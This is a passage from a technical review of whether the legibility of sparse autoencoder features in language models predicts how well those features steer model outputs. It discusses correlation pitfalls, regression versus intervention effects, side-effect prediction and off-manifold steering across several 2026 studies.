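The average across these rows is 0.165, with an interval that includes zero (−0.029 to 0.359). Some of the overall correlation may therefore be due to sparsity affecting both scores. The correlation was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four of the five architectures, but −0.20 and not significant for the fifth, Gated.

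Both scores also depend on the feature's automated description. The steering judge looks for the concept named in that description, so a wrong description tends to lower both the rating and the steering score. This could produce a positive correlation even if readable features were no better at steering.

Other problems could hide a real relationship between ratings and steering. One description was "pronouns and verbs indicating relationships or contributions in various contexts", which fits almost any text, steered or not. Another was about dataset identifiers, which would be hard to work naturally into most answers. The three models' average steering scores were only 0.133 to 0.171 out of 2, leaving little room for good features to stand out.

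The study also compares whole SAEs, and a correlation between averages need not hold for single features. For example, SAE A could have features rated 0.7 and 0.8, with steering scores of 0.3 and 0.2, while SAE B has features rated 0.8 and 0.9, with steering scores of 0.5 and 0.4. B has the higher average on both measures, but within each SAE the higher-rated feature steers worse. The single-feature correlations mentioned earlier were lower than 0.298, at about 0.08 for Kulkarni's image features and slightly negative in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

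### After choosing the features with the largest effects

Wang and colleagues suspected that many features simply can't steer, so they looked for a way to identify the ones that can. They gave the model the prompt "From my experience,", amplified one feature at a time, and measured the change in

−log p₁,

where p₁ is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplification raises p₁ from 0.2 to 0.8, the value falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. They selected features with large changes in either direction, without using their descriptions.

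This at least doubled the average steering score, from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen-2.5-3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B. Selecting by Arad's output score gave 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255, respectively.

The researchers then calculated a second correlation with the ratings, which was −0.069 (95% interval −0.202 to 0.067). They conclude that readability is at best irrelevant among the features that steer best. But this correlation compares an SAE's rating with the *percentage improvement* in its steering score after selection, whereas the first used the steering score itself.

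If selection raises a poorly rated SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a well-rated SAE's from 0.20 to 0.40, the poorly rated SAE improves by 200% and the well-rated one by 100%, but the well-rated one still steers better. A near-zero correlation between ratings and percentage improvement therefore doesn't show that ratings stop predicting steering after selection.

The correlation may have fallen to zero for at least three reasons. SAEs with high ratings tended to start with higher steering scores, which makes a large percentage gain harder. Selection also removes features that hardly affect the output, so if well-rated SAEs steered better mainly because they had fewer of these, their advantage would disappear. Finally, the researchers kept the group of features that steered best for each SAE, and a group could be as small as one feature for each direction of change. Choosing the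 best of several small groups makes the improvement depend more on luck, which weakens any correlation.

### When activity goes with an output but doesn't cause it

Researchers often choose features for steering by looking for those that are active when the model behaves in a certain way. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well this activity predicts the effect of intervening on a feature. They used GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming a country's capital, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer.

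For each feature, they fitted a regression coefficient β. It estimates how much higher F is on prompts where the activation along the feature's direction d is one unit higher. They then steered a little in both directions and calculated the actual effect per unit,

T = [F(h + εd) − F(h − εd)] / (2ε),

where h is the layer's activation and ε is a small number. If the coefficient predicted the effect of steering, β and T would be equal.

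The researchers chose the features with the largest coefficients and measured each feature's coefficient and steering effect on new prompts. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, depending on the model. The gradient had the same sign as the steering effect in every case, but the coefficient had the opposite sign for 50% of the features in GPT-2 (no better than chance), 43% in Gemma-2-2B, 21% in Gemma-2-9B and 40% in Llama.

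β can be large even when T is zero. For example, two neurons might always have the same activation, while only the second affects the output. Whenever the first neuron's activation is one unit higher, so is the output, so β = 1. Changing the first neuron alone does nothing, so T = 0. In a real network, thousands of activations change together from one prompt to the next, and β attributes their combined effect to one feature, so we would expect β to be much larger than T. The wrong signs are a more serious problem, because they would lead someone to steer in the wrong direction.

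Guo and colleagues recommend using the gradient to estimate a feature's effect. This estimate matched T almost exactly for these small pushes, which typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. With pushes five times as large as the feature's highest activation, it was often wrong by more than half.

The regression coefficient can be computed without anyone describing the feature, so it is not a legibility score. But someone who uses an activation description to choose a feature for steering makes a similar inference, that because the feature is active when the concept is present, amplifying it should produce the concept. Even a perfect description of when the feature fires wouldn't make that inference valid.

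*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) found the same gap when AI agents searched for features. Several agents found features that almost perfectly separated texts with a concept from texts without it, but very few of these features steered the model reliably.

### Consistent effects and side effects

Hoang and colleagues ablated features in different contexts and found that a feature may influence the output strongly without pushing it the same way each time. They distinguish *value-like* features, which relate to stored facts such as a city's country, from *pointer-like* features, which support operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

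Across three SAEs, 10,632 value-like features had enough data for this analysis, and only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. Among 239 features selected for copying, rule-following and translation tasks, only three did. This makes sense for copying, since the same operation should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

Removing nine such features together still cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task that required matching words to labels given in the prompt. Removing nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. A person might be able to describe what such features do, but no fixed steering adjustment could reproduce it.

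Hoang and colleagues compare effects over the whole vocabulary, which is a demanding standard. A feature might promote "France" every time and still look inconsistent because its effects on thousands of other tokens vary, so their result doesn't mean that almost no feature can promote a chosen word.

Some of these differences are predictable. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured two properties of 300 features in each of four models. *Stability* is how similar a feature's effects are across contexts, and *collateral* is how many later features it disturbs, relative to the size of its effect on the output. Duan predicted both from information available before steering, such as how close the feature's direction is to others and which tokens it promotes directly.

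The rank correlation between predicted and measured stability was 0.55 in GPT-2, 0.59 in Pythia-70M, 0.40 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B. On new texts, features that Duan predicted would steer cleanly were more stable only in GPT-2 and Pythia, and caused less collateral in every model except Pythia. The most useful predictor differed between models, so a rule that works for one may fail for another.

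Khan, Channawar and colleagues (*Look Before You Steer*, 2026) predicted how strong a push a feature needs. They looked for the smallest push that raised a model's refusal rate on a set of safety-related prompts by at least 10 percentage points. Features with many similar directions nearby tended to need weaker pushes, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.546. However, Duan found that GPT-2 features with close neighbours tended to disturb a larger number of later features.

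Overlap between feature directions could explain both results. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding four units of one also moves the activations two units along the other. This helps when both directions promote the desired behaviour and causes side effects when they don't.

Duan and Khan's group tested predictors that come mostly from an SAE's weights and activation statistics, which a short description of the feature would not reveal. The group did not test legibility scores.

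### Steering and a feature's normal role

Even a perfect steering score would not show what a feature does when the model runs normally. Steering often requires activating a feature much more strongly than the network ever does by itself. To calculate an output score, for example, Arad and colleagues add ten times the activation of the most active feature in the prompt.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, random steering vectors almost always move activations to values that the model doesn't produce naturally, and extends the result to vectors calculated from real examples. Steering's effects may therefore depend on pathways that the model normally doesn't use.

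The path of the push matters as well as its size. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a ring. A straight push from Monday towards Thursday cuts across the middle, where no day lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight pushes with pushes that follow the curve of natural activations, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Following the curve produced outputs more like the model's normal ones. A correctly described feature could therefore steer badly because a straight push is the wrong intervention.

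A feature can also get a low steering score because it does something other than make the model write about the concept it detects. For example, a feature might fire on "not" and cause later layers to reverse the meaning of a sentence. Amplifying it might confuse the model's reasoning without making it write about negation, so a judge looking for negation would give it 0. Ablating it could still ruin the model's answers to questions that contain "not". The pointer-like features are a real example, since they matter a great deal but have no fixed word to promote.

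A direction can also steer a model's output even if the model never uses that direction when it processes text on the same topic. For example, the output weights turn directions into token scores, so one can use those weights to construct a direction that promotes "hair". Adding enough of it would make the model write "hair".

### Where activation evidence helps

Knowing what activates a feature can still help predict its effect, especially when the comparison is well controlled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) studied a driving model by changing one thing in a road image: turning a green light red, adding a stop sign or adding a pedestrian. The researchers then amplified the features that responded most to each change. Features that became more active after the change also tended to increase braking when amplified.

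The prediction is easier in this experiment than for most language features. The original and edited images differ in only one respect, so there are fewer other explanations for a feature's response. The expected effect is also a single quantity, braking, whereas a language feature can influence thousands of tokens.

The best case for language models comes from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, who used human labels instead of automated descriptions. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature of Gemma-2-9B, they checked whether the share of a post's tokens that activate the feature could predict the post's tags. They scored each match with a version of F1,

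2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correctly identified posts, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed posts. The weight w adjusts for how common the tag is. With their settings, a tag on 1% of posts has w ≈ 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a missed post. This penalises labels that are too narrow for what the feature detects.

The researchers kept the 50 best matches that also passed a minimum output score. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's reference score on AxBench, though asking for the concept in the prompt worked better. When they selected features using only the match between activations and tags, they found the features "surprisingly causal" of their labels, meaning that the features could produce the labelled concept.

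Some of the improvement over AxBench's original results may come from choosing a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all. The study also covers only the best matches, so it doesn't show that small differences in legibility scores matter. Jørgensen and Hansen found that both sparse and less sparse SAEs could steer well, but Wang and colleagues found a clear link between ratings and steering only among the sparsest. Better labels may make activation evidence useful for more kinds of SAE than automated ratings suggest.
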